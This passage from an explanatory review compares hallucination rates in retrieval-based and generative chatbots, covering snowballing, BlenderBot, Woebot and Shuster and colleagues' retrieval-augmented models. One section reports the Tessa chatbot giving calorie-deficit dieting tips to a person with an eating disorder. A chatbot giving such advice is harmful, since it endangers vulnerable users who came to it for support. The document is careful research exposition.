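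The two measures can rank models differently. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invented the names of software packages, the ready-made components that programmers install. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned, at 5.02%, but the lowest rate per answer, at 2.15%. It refused 31.51% of the prompts, and a refusal counts as an answer without an invented name. The lowest rate per mention among the five models, 3.63%, was almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in an earlier study of 2024 models.

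Some published figures also use different standards for claims and answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* charts results for prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. For gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning version of GPT-5, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of answers contained a major error. The two rates are close, even though answers averaged more than seven claims, because only the claim rate includes minor errors. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%.

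### Do early errors cause later ones?

The formula assumes that one error doesn't change the chance of another. That is unlikely in generated text, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones. One error can therefore lead to more, which researchers call snowballing. For example, a help desk chatbot that has wrongly written "We close at 6 p.m. on Saturdays" may go on to say that librarians will answer questions until 6 p.m.

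The effect of snowballing on the 45% risk depends on how the 2% error rate is defined. If 2% is the chance of an error when every earlier claim was right, the risk is still 45%, and snowballing only adds errors to answers that already have one. If 2% is the average over all claims, the errors are concentrated in fewer answers, so the risk is lower. For example, if errors always came in blocks of three, a 30-claim answer would have ten chances to go wrong instead of 30, and the risk would be 18%.

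ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, looked for snowballing in 16 fairly small open models. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure, and wrote five factual questions about each with the help of a language model. Every model answered the questions one at a time and then all five in a single long answer. Nearly all the models did better with separate questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

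Errors also tended to follow errors. After three wrong facts in a row, the next was right 24% of the time, compared with 57% after four right ones. Ul Islam and colleagues take this as confirmation of snowballing. But a model that knows little about an obscure topic will produce a run of errors even if none of them causes the next, so the pattern alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

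Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the cause more directly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changing only the requested length. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

To test whether early errors cause later ones, the researchers made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. One altered sentence changed the actor Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the accuracy of everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. An error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, but the effect then disappeared.

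Length itself did not cause the errors either. GPT-4o's 200-word passages about a person's career were about 92.5% accurate whether they followed 100 or 400 words about another part of the person's life.

The best-fitting explanation is that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when each part got its own 400-word text and 88.3% when the two shared one. A longer text on a single subject forces the model to include details about which it has less information. For instance, in a 200-word biography of an Indian judge, GPT-4o added a wrong year for his promotion to chief justice, an error absent from the 100-word version.

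The planted errors were a mild test of snowballing, since a wrong birth date has little bearing on the rest of an actor's life, while a wrong closing time affects everything the help desk says about Saturday evening. Other evidence is mixed. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in hallucinated claims toward the end of answers, but Fan and colleagues found that errors increase in later turns of a conversation. Early errors are probably most harmful when later claims depend on them.

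### Well-documented topics

All these measurements require a person or program to split an answer into claims and check each one. FActScore (2023) does this for biographies, and its score is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. It can count true claims as errors. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly named the director of a film he was in, but FActScore marked the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's Wikipedia page didn't name the director. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, FActScore agreed with human judges on 70% of claims. Their own method, which searches Google for any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed on 89%.

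LongFact, from 2024, is a set of questions that ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or about particular objects, such as people and places. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives the share of false claims on LongFact and on FActScore's biography questions when models had no web access. Another model with a browser, o3, did the checking:

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
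|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

A generative chatbot can thus get about 99% of its claims right without retrieving anything. But GPT-4o, an older model, did slightly better on LongFact than gpt-5-thinking, so the low error rates reflect the choice of questions as much as progress in the models. Fan and colleagues note that LongFact's topics are usually well documented on the web. This fits Kalai and Vempala's theory, in which the facts at risk are those that the training text mentions only once. Gpt-5-thinking's error rate was about three times as high on the biographies, which include less famous people.

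OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where users had flagged mistakes. But even when the error rate is low, longer answers are more likely to contain an error. At gpt-5-thinking's rate of 1.1% per claim, an answer with 30 independent claims would have a 28% chance of containing at least one.

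## What do direct comparisons of the two kinds of chatbot show?

All of those error rates come from generative models. To find out whether a retrieval-based system makes fewer false statements, researchers would have to ask both kinds of system the same questions and check every reply. Facebook's AI researchers compared the two in three studies between 2018 and 2020, but they mainly measured how much people liked the conversation.

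### Chatbots that discuss Wikipedia topics

For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected 22,311 conversations between pairs of online workers on topics such as Gouda cheese and bowling. One person in each pair, the "wizard", saw passages from Wikipedia and could base each message on a sentence from them. The other saw no passages and played a curious learner. The researchers then trained chatbots to take the wizard's place.

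The retrieval-based chatbots took their replies from the training conversations. Each kind of chatbot had a version with access to Wikipedia and a version without. The retrieval-based chatbot with access used Wikipedia only to choose a reply. It added a weighted sum of the vectors of relevant Wikipedia sentences to the conversation's vector, then scored the stored replies as usual. The generative chatbot with access picked one Wikipedia sentence and used it to write a reply, an early form of RAG.

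People chatted with one of the systems for three to five turns and rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. Some topics also appeared in the training conversations, and others were new:

| Wizard | Liking, familiar topics | Liking, new topics | Overlap with Wikipedia, familiar topics | Overlap, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.13 | 4.34 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval-based, no Wikipedia | 3.33 | 3.12 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
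| Retrieval-based, with Wikipedia | 3.43 | 3.14 | 23.4 | 16.3 |
| Generative, no Wikipedia | 2.11 | 2.54 | 15.3 | 10.1 |
| Generative, with Wikipedia | 2.92 | 2.93 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

People liked the retrieval-based chatbots significantly more. The overlap columns compare a speaker's words with the first ten sentences of the topic's Wikipedia article, which Dinan and colleagues used as a rough measure of how much knowledge the speaker showed. The generative chatbot with Wikipedia scored by far the highest, but the overlap doesn't measure accuracy. On familiar topics, human wizards scored lower than every chatbot, presumably because they used their own words and talked about themselves.

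The overlap scores do show the effect of coverage. On new topics, the score of the retrieval-based chatbot with Wikipedia fell from 23.4 to 16.3, because its pool of responses came from conversations about other subjects. The generative chatbot's score fell only from 30.0 to 26.2, because it could write about whatever sentence it had found.

Both kinds of chatbot made odd statements in the published sample conversations. The retrieval-based chatbot told a user that it had a Kindle, and in its next message that it used to have a Nook, a rival e-reader, but had grown out of it. People wrote those sentences, perhaps truthfully, but they were false when the chatbot repeated them. The generative chatbot answered a user who wanted better water pressure with remarks on the history of showers, including "it is required manual transport of both fresh and waste water." The study did not count false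 statements by either kind.

### Seeming knowledgeable

Ratings from 1 to 5 are hard to compare because some people score more generously than others. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) instead had judges read two whole conversations side by side and choose between the two chatbots. They first tested 13 wordings of their questions and kept those on which judges agreed most often.

They applied the method to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on new topics. Both chatbots could use Wikipedia. When asked whom they would rather talk to at length, judges preferred the retrieval-based chatbot to the generative one by 63% to 37%. When asked which speaker was more knowledgeable, judges chose the retrieval-based chatbot over the generative one by 70% to 30%, and over the human wizards by 53% to 47%.

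This second question comes closer to measuring factual accuracy, but judges answered it from their impression of the conversation, without checking facts. The generative chatbot had used much more of Wikipedia's wording in these conversations, yet it seemed less knowledgeable to them. Judges may have found sentences written by people easier to trust. If so, they would also have been more likely to trust a false sentence that the retrieval chatbot had stored.

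Li and colleagues also compared chatbots that played made-up characters. The poly-encoder, a retrieval-based model, beat all five generative models, with 53% to 69% of the votes. Its closest competitor had won a 2018 competition in which almost all of the 23 entries were generative. But an older retrieval-based model, trained only on the character conversations, lost to most of the same generative models, so selecting stored replies was not enough to make a chatbot engaging. The test also could not have measured factual accuracy very well, because much of what the chatbots said was about the lives of invented people.

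### Longer replies reverse the result

Generative chatbots overtook retrieval-based ones in 2020, in the experiments by Roller and colleagues that produced Facebook's BlenderBot. The researchers first had each model talk to itself and asked judges which one they would prefer to talk to. A retrieval-based model with 256 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat a generative model with 90 million by 67% to 33%.

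The generator chose its replies with beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable. This tends to produce short replies, which judges found dull, so the researchers set a minimum length of 20 tokens. In a larger generator, the minimum raised the average length from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other.

They then repeated the comparison with human conversation partners and the new length rule. This time, the same 90-million-parameter generator beat the retrieval-based model by 71% to 29%. Roller and colleagues attribute the reversal to the longer replies, though the switch from self-chat to human partners may have contributed. Longer replies usually contain more claims, so the length rule may also have added factual errors.

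Roller and colleagues compared their larger generators with Google's Meena, which was also generative, but never with a retrieval-based model. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model won 75% of the comparisons with Meena, and their 9.4-billion-parameter model won 67%. Against conversations between two humans, they won 49% and 45%. The claim that BlenderBot proves large generative models beat retrieval therefore combines two separate results, neither of which concerns factual accuracy.

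Giving the 2.7-billion-parameter model access to Wikipedia made it less popular, and it won only 61% of its comparisons with Meena. The researchers suggest that this may be because the conversations, which began with "Hi!" and mostly stayed on shallow subjects, rarely called for much knowledge. They also suggest that the model may have brought in knowledge unnecessarily or used it incorrectly. Roller and colleagues could fairly easily provoke factual errors from their models, although such errors were rare in the workers' chats. A chatbot could do well in this test while being unreliable on any question with a definite answer.

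### Retrieve-and-refine

The BlenderBot experiments included a third design, in which a generator receives a stored reply and writes the final version. *Retrieve and Refine* (2018) had introduced this design to fix the short, generic replies of generative chatbots. In that study, human judges preferred it to either retrieval or generation alone.

As in any retrieval-based system, a retriever first chooses the best stored reply. The program then adds that reply to the end of the conversation, after a separator, and passes the combined text to the generator. The generator writes a reply, which may copy all, some or none of the stored one.

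In practice, generators often learn to copy nothing from the retrieved text. Suppose that in one of the library's training conversations a user asks about Saturday and the librarian answers, "Five o'clock, so you've still got time!" The retriever finds "On Saturdays the library closes at 5 p.m.", which is a good answer but shares hardly any words with the one the generator has to predict. For a question like "How are you?", the stored reply and the real one may have nothing in common. Since the retrieved text seldom helps with the prediction, the generator can lower its loss just as well by ignoring it.

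To make copying worthwhile, Roller and colleagues sometimes replaced the retrieved reply with the real one during training, a method called α-blending. The number α (alpha) is the share of training examples with this swap. At zero, the model tends to behave like an ordinary generator. As α approaches one, copying is nearly always the best strategy, and the model behaves more like a retrieval-based system. The researchers used 0.5 in their comparisons. They had less trouble with Wikipedia sentences, because the Wizard of Wikipedia data pair each reply with the sentence the wizard based it on.

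No matter how high α is, the generator can change "5 p.m." to "6 p.m." while copying, so the guarantee of a fixed pool no longer applies.

In the first self-chat test, retrieve-and-refine beat the generator by 60% to 40% and lost to retrieval by the same margin. With the minimum reply length, it beat retrieval by 70% to 30%, but its 56% to 44% lead over the plain generator could be due to chance. Retrieve-and-refine had mainly made replies livelier, and setting a minimum length did much the same. The tests did not measure whether retrieve-and-refine also reduced factual errors.

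### The tutoring comparison

*Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring*, the 2023 study of Italian tutoring, includes the most direct measure of correctness in any of these studies. Four annotators rated a sample of 60 examples on a three-point scale, judging among other things whether each reply was factually correct and respected the concepts in the lesson. The retrieval-based model and the three generative models all scored about as well as the human tutors, so selecting stored replies brought no visible gain in correctness.

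The generators had little opportunity to invent anything in this test, because the lessons covered a small set of phrases and the generators received the correct translations and grammar rules as part of their input. The retrieval-based model scored its stored replies against the conversation alone. Its agreement with the lesson material was 0.344, compared with 0.680 for the best generator. The difference in input accounts for only part of that gap, since the best generator still reached 0.571 without the translations and rules.

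Errors did appear in a harder test, in which two expert speakers of Italian rephrased 20 of the conversations while a generative model replied. In 45% of these conversations, the model made mistakes such as a wrong translation or a wrong verdict on the student's answer. The test did not include the retrieval-based model, so it can't show whether that model would have done better.

### Woebot with and without generation

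More recent evidence comes from Woebot, a mental health app whose chatbot guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, such as questioning a negative thought. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that Woebot's maker ran in October and November 2023, which randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a generative or a rules-based version for two weeks. The generative version used OpenAI models from before ChatGPT, with filters that checked both users' messages and the models' replies.

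Afterward, members of the study team checked all 2,207 generated messages for medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. They found none, and Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred. But the reviewers did not check whether the messages' statements were true, and they did no equivalent review for the rules-based version.

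Four messages passed although the reviewers considered them undesirable. Three were replies in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth was a reply to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. The chatbot said this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories," though the user had mentioned neither.

The trial compared the accuracy of the two versions' replies on only one measure. Woebot told users what it understood their problem to be, and they said whether it was right. The generative version was right in 286 of 292 cases (98%), and the rules-based version in 178 of 258 (69%). A system that sorts problems into prepared categories will sometimes choose one that doesn't fit, whereas a generator can restate what the user has just written. Users reported similar satisfaction with both versions, and the trial was too small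 to settle which was better overall.

Neither version was available to the general public. In April 2025 the company announced that it would retire the Woebot app on June 30, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

### Tessa

The chatbot Tessa is a common example of the dangers of adding generation to a scripted system. Researchers built it to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit. It could give only a limited number of prewritten responses. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails."

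Cass, the company that ran Tessa, upgraded it in 2022 with a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with such disorders. It offered weight-loss tips, including a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down within a day of receiving her screenshots. Less than a week earlier, it had announced plans to replace its helpline staff with Tessa, Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. NEDA said it had not known about the upgrade, while Cass said its contract covered the change.

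The incident shows what can happen when a chatbot can depart from vetted text, but it is weak evidence about invented facts. Maxwell herself said the advice might sound harmless to most people. It was harmful because it was given to someone with an eating disorder, so the error resembles a mismatched reply more than a false statement, although a model apparently composed it. The researchers who wrote Tessa's script would not have put dieting tips in the pool of replies, so a retriever could not have chosen them.

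Some of Tessa's bad advice may not have come from the generative feature. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass's chief executive said the message was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If the chief executive was right, this was a failure of stored text.

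*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes another bad reply. When a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, Tessa answered, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" The article treats such replies as evidence that Tessa was not truly rule-based, but a scripted chatbot that failed to recognize the user's distress could have chosen the same line from its pool of replies.

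### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how many false statements a retrieval-based system and a generative chatbot make when answering the same factual questions. The tutoring study comes closest, but its sample is small and its subject very narrow. Such comparisons appear to be rare, so the claim that retrieval-based systems hallucinate less rests largely on how they work and on experiments with RAG, in which a model still writes every reply.

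One reason for the gap is that researchers saw little need to check text that people had written in advance, so they rarely studied the safety of older, scripted mental health chatbots (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*). Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots, none of which used a standard measure of hallucination. One chatbot cited articles that did not exist, and another gave inappropriate medical advice and needed human correction 13 times. Because no scripted chatbot was tested with the same users, these cases can't show how much safer stored replies would have been. Olisaeloka and colleagues call for trials that compare generative chatbots with rule-based ones.

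A good comparison should record mismatches as well as false statements, because the result could depend on which is measured. Suppose two versions of the library's help desk answer the same 100 questions. The retrieval-based version gives 80 right answers, 2 out-of-date ones and 18 that are true but don't answer the question. The generative version gives 88 right answers and 12 invented ones. The retrieval-based version makes fewer false statements (2 compared with 12), but leaves more questions without a right answer (20 compared with 12).

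## How much did retrieval reduce hallucination in Shuster and colleagues' experiments?

Without a direct comparison, writers usually take a number from the 2021 study by Shuster and colleagues, which compared generative chatbots with and without access to Wikipedia. Judges found false statements in 68.2% of replies from a generator without retrieval and 7.9% of those from the best version with it. The experiment measured how much retrieved passages help a generator, and the benefit depended on how the program combined several passages into one reply.

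### Finding the passages

Most of the experiments used BART-Large, a model with 400 million parameters, as the generator. Its encoder turns the input into vectors, and its decoder uses those vectors to generate a reply one token at a time.

The researchers added the Dense Passage Retriever to this. It is a bi-encoder like the ones that choose stored replies, except that it scores passages of evidence. It searched a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and usually returned the five with the highest scores. The RAG models also convert these scores into probabilities.

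In the formulas below, x is the conversation, z is a retrieved passage, y is the reply and y_i is the reply's i-th token. P(z | x) is the probability the retriever assigns to passage z given the conversation, and P(y_i | x, z, earlier tokens) is the probability the generator assigns to y_i given the conversation, the passage and the reply's earlier tokens.

### RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token

RAG-Sequence works out the probability of a whole reply from each passage separately, and then takes a weighted average:

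P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Π_i P(y_i | x, z, earlier tokens)

Here Σ_z means adding up over the passages, and Π_i means multiplying over the tokens. RAG-Token does the same two operations in the opposite order. It averages over the passages at every token and then multiplies the results:

P(y | x) = Π_i Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y_i | x, z, earlier tokens)

The change lets one reply mix facts from different passages. Suppose someone asks the help desk "When do you close on Saturday?" and the retriever returns two pages. The page about the main library, which closes at 5 p.m., has a probability of 0.6, and the page about a science branch, which closes at 6 p.m., has a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that the generator copies both the building's name and the closing time from whichever page it is given.

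RAG-Sequence then gives a probability of 0.6 to "The main library closes at 5" and 0.4 to "The science branch closes at 6", both of which are true. RAG-Token also gives "main library" a probability of 0.6, but when it reaches the closing time, it averages the two pages again with the same weights. The token "6" therefore still gets 0.4, even though the reply has already named the main library. The false replies "The main library closes at 6" and "The science branch closes at 5" each have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which adds up to nearly half.

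Real models should do better than this. After writing "The main library closes at", a well-trained generator may assign a lower probability to "6" because the branch's page doesn't give the main library's closing time. The program can also search for the most probable reply instead of drawing tokens at random. But RAG-Token's formula doesn't require the name and the time to come from the same page.

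RAG-Token can draw on both pages in one answer, which is useful when the right answer needs both, as in "The main library closes at 5 and the science branch at 6." In RAG-Sequence, the generator would have to produce that whole sentence with only one of the pages as input.

### RAG-Turn

When a conversation changes subject, a retriever that treats the whole exchange as one query can keep returning passages about the old subject. If a user has spent several messages on a lost card before asking about Saturday, most of the passages may concern cards. Shuster and colleagues proposed RAG-Turn, which retrieves separately for different turns of the conversation. In their main experiments, it retrieved one set of passages for the latest turn and another for all the earlier turns combined.

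One version, Doc-Then-Turn, averages over the passages within each turn and then over the turns, again at every token. If x_t is turn t, the calculation amounts to

P(y | x) = Π_i average over t of [ Σ_z P(z | x_t) × P(y_i | x_t, z, earlier tokens) ]

A reply can therefore combine a passage about lost cards with one about opening hours. The Doc-Only version applies RAG-Token's formula to each turn separately, writes one candidate reply per turn, and runs the generator again to score the candidates. It can still blend two passages fetched for the same turn. Two other versions pool the passages from all turns and apply the ordinary RAG-Token or RAG-Sequence formula.

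### Fusion-in-Decoder and FiD-RAG

Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) does no averaging. The encoder reads each passage alongside the conversation, one passage at a time, and the program joins all the resulting vectors into one long list. The decoder can draw on the whole list at every token:

P(y | x) = Π_i P(y_i | x, z_1, …, z_k, earlier tokens)

where k is the number of passages. With both library pages available at once, the decoder can learn that "main library" and "5" belong together. It can also get this wrong, and because the formula has no P(z | x), it treats the last passage on the list as no less relevant than the first.

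In RAG, the retriever's probabilities are part of the formula for the reply. If a passage helped to predict what the human speaker wrote, training raises that passage's score for similar conversations. Training changes only the vectors for conversations, because recomputing 21 million passage vectors would take too long. FiD's formula omits the retriever's probabilities, so its retriever gets no such feedback and remains as it was before training.

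The retriever had originally learned from trivia and search questions, not conversations. On new topics, its top five passages included the human speaker's source sentence only 11.1% of the time. After the retriever was trained as part of RAG-Token, that rose to 33.7%.

FiD-RAG combines the strengths of both methods by training a retriever with RAG and then using it with FiD. The training command on *Reducing Hallucination in Conversational Agents*, the project page by Shuster, Poff and colleagues, loads the retriever from the trained RAG-Token model.

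### The conversations and the judges

The researchers used two collections of conversations, Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU_DoG, in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia. The Wizard of Wikipedia test set includes 58 topics that never appear in the training conversations. CMU_DoG has 4,112 conversations about 30 movies, and the researchers set aside two of the movies as new topics. CMU_DoG normally supplies a model with the relevant paragraph, but here the models had to search all of Wikipedia for evidence.

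Human judges evaluated replies only for Wizard of Wikipedia, and only on the new topics. They read 100 replies from each model and judged whether each reply made sense, whether it was engaging, whether it contained some correct knowledge, and whether some of it was factually incorrect or mixed up separate ideas. They could also mark a reply's accuracy as unclear.

The judges were researchers from the laboratory that ran the study. They had good material for checking facts: the human speaker's real reply, the Wikipedia text behind it, and the retrieved passage that best matched the model's reply. But BART-Large on its own retrieved no passage, so the judges could presumably tell which replies were its. Judges who expected retrieval to help might have read those replies more suspiciously. The gap is too large for that to be the whole explanation, though outside judges would have made the numbers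 more convincing.

### Why ordinary word overlap misleads

Human judgment is slow, so most of the comparisons relied on automatic scores. A common one, F1, measures how many words a model's reply shares with the reply a person gave:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's reply + words in the comparison text)

In one exchange about Elvis Presley, the human speaker was asked for a favorite song and wrote, "I always liked 'Hounddog.' My grandpa heard Elvis sing it live in Memphis." BART-Large, without retrieval, replied that it loved all of his albums and added, "I think my favorite is 'Love Me Do' which came out in 1999." That claim is invented, since "Love Me Do" is a Beatles song from 1962 and Presley died in 1977. FiD-RAG, which uses retrieval, chose "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly described it as a number one hit from 1956.

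BART-Large's 19-word reply shares "I", "my" and "in" with the human's 13-word reply, which gives an F1 of 6 ÷ 32, or about 19%. FiD-RAG's 20-word reply shares only "I" and "in", which gives 4 ÷ 33, or about 12%. BART-Large's false reply scores higher because it happens to contain "my".

Knowledge F1 uses the same formula as ordinary F1 but compares the model's reply with the Wikipedia text that the human speaker relied on. When Shuster and colleagues added RAG-Token to BART-Large, ordinary F1 on familiar topics rose only from 21.0 to 22.5, while Knowledge F1 rose from 17.7 to 26.0. Across the models that people judged, Knowledge F1 correlated at −0.95 with the hallucination rate, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1.

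Knowledge F1 still measures wording. "The main library closes at 6" would score nearly as well as the correct sentence, because only one word differs. A higher score also isn't always better. The human speakers' replies scored 35.9 on familiar Wizard of Wikipedia topics, while a model that recited its source would score 100 but be tedious to talk to.

The gains on CMU_DoG were much smaller. For movies that appeared in the training conversations, retrieval raised Knowledge F1 from 6.6 to 8.2 and lowered ordinary F1 from 15.8 to 14.8. The human replies scored only 5.2 on Knowledge F1, which means they rarely used Wikipedia's wording, so the metric may be a poor measure of accuracy on this dataset.

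### What "over 60%" means

The judges' verdicts are below, with ranges showing rough 95% intervals that treat each model's replies as a random sample of 100. The published percentages are not whole numbers, so the actual totals must have differed a little from 100, perhaps because some verdicts were unclear.

| Model | Passages | Some hallucination | Rough range | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
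|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large alone | none | 68.2% | 59–77% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 5–17% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 11–26% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 15–31% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| RAG-Token with poly-encoder | 5 | 20.9% | 14–30% | 97.7% | 77.9% |
| RAG-Turn, Doc-Then-Turn | 5 | 15.6% | 10–24% | 94.3% | 73.0% |
| RAG-Turn, Doc-Only | 5 | 21.0% | 14–30% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
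| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 4–15% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 13–29% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

In their introduction, Shuster and colleagues describe their best models as "reducing hallucinated responses by over 60%" without explaining the calculation. They may have subtracted the two rates, since FiD-RAG with five passages lowered hallucination from 68.2% to 7.9%, a drop of 60.3 percentage points. In relative terms, that drop is 60.3 ÷ 68.2, or 88%. The smallest relative reduction, for RAG-Token with 25 passages, is 68%. "Over 60%" is therefore true on either reading, but a reader who takes it as a relative reduction will underestimate the best result.

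The reduction in hallucination is too large for sampling error to explain. Even if BART-Large's true rate were 59%, the bottom of its range, and RAG-Token's with 25 passages were 31%, the top of its range, retrieval would have cut hallucination almost in half. The ranking of the retrieval models is much less certain. FiD-RAG hallucinated in about two fewer replies per hundred than RAG-Sequence. Chance could explain both that difference and the one between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token with five passages.

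A reply could count as both knowledgeable and hallucinated, because evaluators judged only whether some of it fit each description. RAG-Token with a poly-encoder, which rescored the passages more carefully, included correct knowledge in 97.7% of its replies and a hallucination in 20.9%. At least about 18% must therefore have contained both, and users may find hallucinations harder to catch in these replies than in ones that are wrong throughout.

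The large reduction is also partly due to a weak baseline. BART-Large was a small model even in 2021, and the judges tested it only on topics absent from its training conversations. Its Knowledge F1 was 14% lower on such topics than on familiar ones, while that of RAG-Token with a poly-encoder was 8% lower. A generator that already gets most facts right can improve by far fewer percentage points, so the 60-point drop does not apply to current models.

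### More passages, more hallucination

FiD-RAG hallucinated in 19.8% of replies when given 25 passages, up from 7.9% with five, despite having more evidence. That increase is unlikely to be chance, although its rough range is wide, from 2 to 21 points. RAG-Token's rate also rose, from 17.0% to 21.5%, but that increase could easily be chance.

Knowledge F1 points the same way with much more data. These are the scores on familiar topics:

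| Passages | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token | FiD-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 27.9 | 26.0 | 27.7 |
| 25 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 21.2 |
| 50 | 27.8 | 23.9 | 18.0 |

With 100 passages FiD-RAG scored 15.9, which is lower than the 17.7 that BART-Large managed with no passages at all.

Shuster and colleagues connect the problem to designs that combine information from several passages, and the table fits that explanation. Extra passages did not affect the scores of RAG-Sequence, which writes from one passage at a time. RAG-Token's scores declined gradually, perhaps because the retriever's probabilities give poor passages little weight. FiD-RAG lacks those weights, and its scores declined fastest. But later passages also tend to be less relevant, so they could cause errors even if a model doesn't combine facts from different passages. The scores can't separate the two effects. Judges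 did not assess RAG-Sequence with 25 passages, which would have been a useful check.

Going from one retrieved passage to 25 raised RAG-Token's ordinary F1 from 21.9 to 22.6 and improved its predictions of the human replies, but lowered its Knowledge F1 by three points. Developers who watched only the usual measures might have missed that drop.

When FiD-RAG with a poly-encoder picked tokens more randomly, its Knowledge F1 fell from 27.8 to 20.2. A larger generator also scored lower with RAG-Token, where a BlenderBot model of 90 million parameters scored 23.9 and one of about 3 billion scored 20.2. The researchers suggest that the larger model may have relied on its own fluency instead of the passages. Limiting retrieval to the openings of roughly 3,000 relevant articles raised RAG-Token's score on new topics from 22.7 to 26.3, presumably because it left fewer irrelevant passages to fetch.

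### The cost in conversation

Judges found 85.5% of BART-Large's replies engaging, compared with 71.2% of RAG-Sequence's, a difference of 14.3 points with a range of roughly 3 to 26. Shuster and colleagues describe the losses in engagement across their models as slight, though RAG-Sequence's seems larger than that. They attribute the losses to replies that stuck too closely to the retrieved text.

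Engagingness did not always fall. RAG-Turn's Doc-Only version kept it at 85.0%, though it hallucinated in 21.0% of replies. FiD-RAG with five passages had the lowest hallucination rate and was engaging 78.0% of the time. The better choice depends on the job. Dull replies may be acceptable at a library help desk, but a chatbot meant for company may lose users because of them.

### BlenderBot 2, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3

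A fixed copy of Wikipedia goes out of date, as the reply about Thierry Henry's job had shown, so the group turned to web search. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) trained a model to write a search query, send it to Bing and pass the results to a generator through FiD. Paid online workers chatted with the models and marked 5.3% of the search model's replies as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% for the same generator without search. With about 760 replies per model, that difference could be due to chance. The search model also blended facts. It credited the singer Bruno Mars, who had collaborated with Cardi B on other songs, with work on her song "Bodak Yellow".

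These rates are far below the 68.2% for BART-Large, but the tests were very different. The workers marked errors while chatting as an assigned character, whereas the laboratory's judges checked each reply against evidence.

BlenderBot 2 combined search with a long-term memory. Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) reported that hallucinations fell from 9.1% for the first BlenderBot to 3.0%. The more detailed results in ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0* include a test in which the same model chose whether to search the web, consult its memory or do neither. Its rate was then 6.0%, so about half of the improvement disappeared when search was optional.

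In *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent blending by adding a step. Their system, SeeKeR, writes a query, copies the most relevant text from the results, and then composes a reply from that text. Workers marked 3.94% of its replies as incorrect, compared with 4.21% for BlenderBot 2 and 9.14% for the original BlenderBot. The gap between SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 is about two replies in 800.

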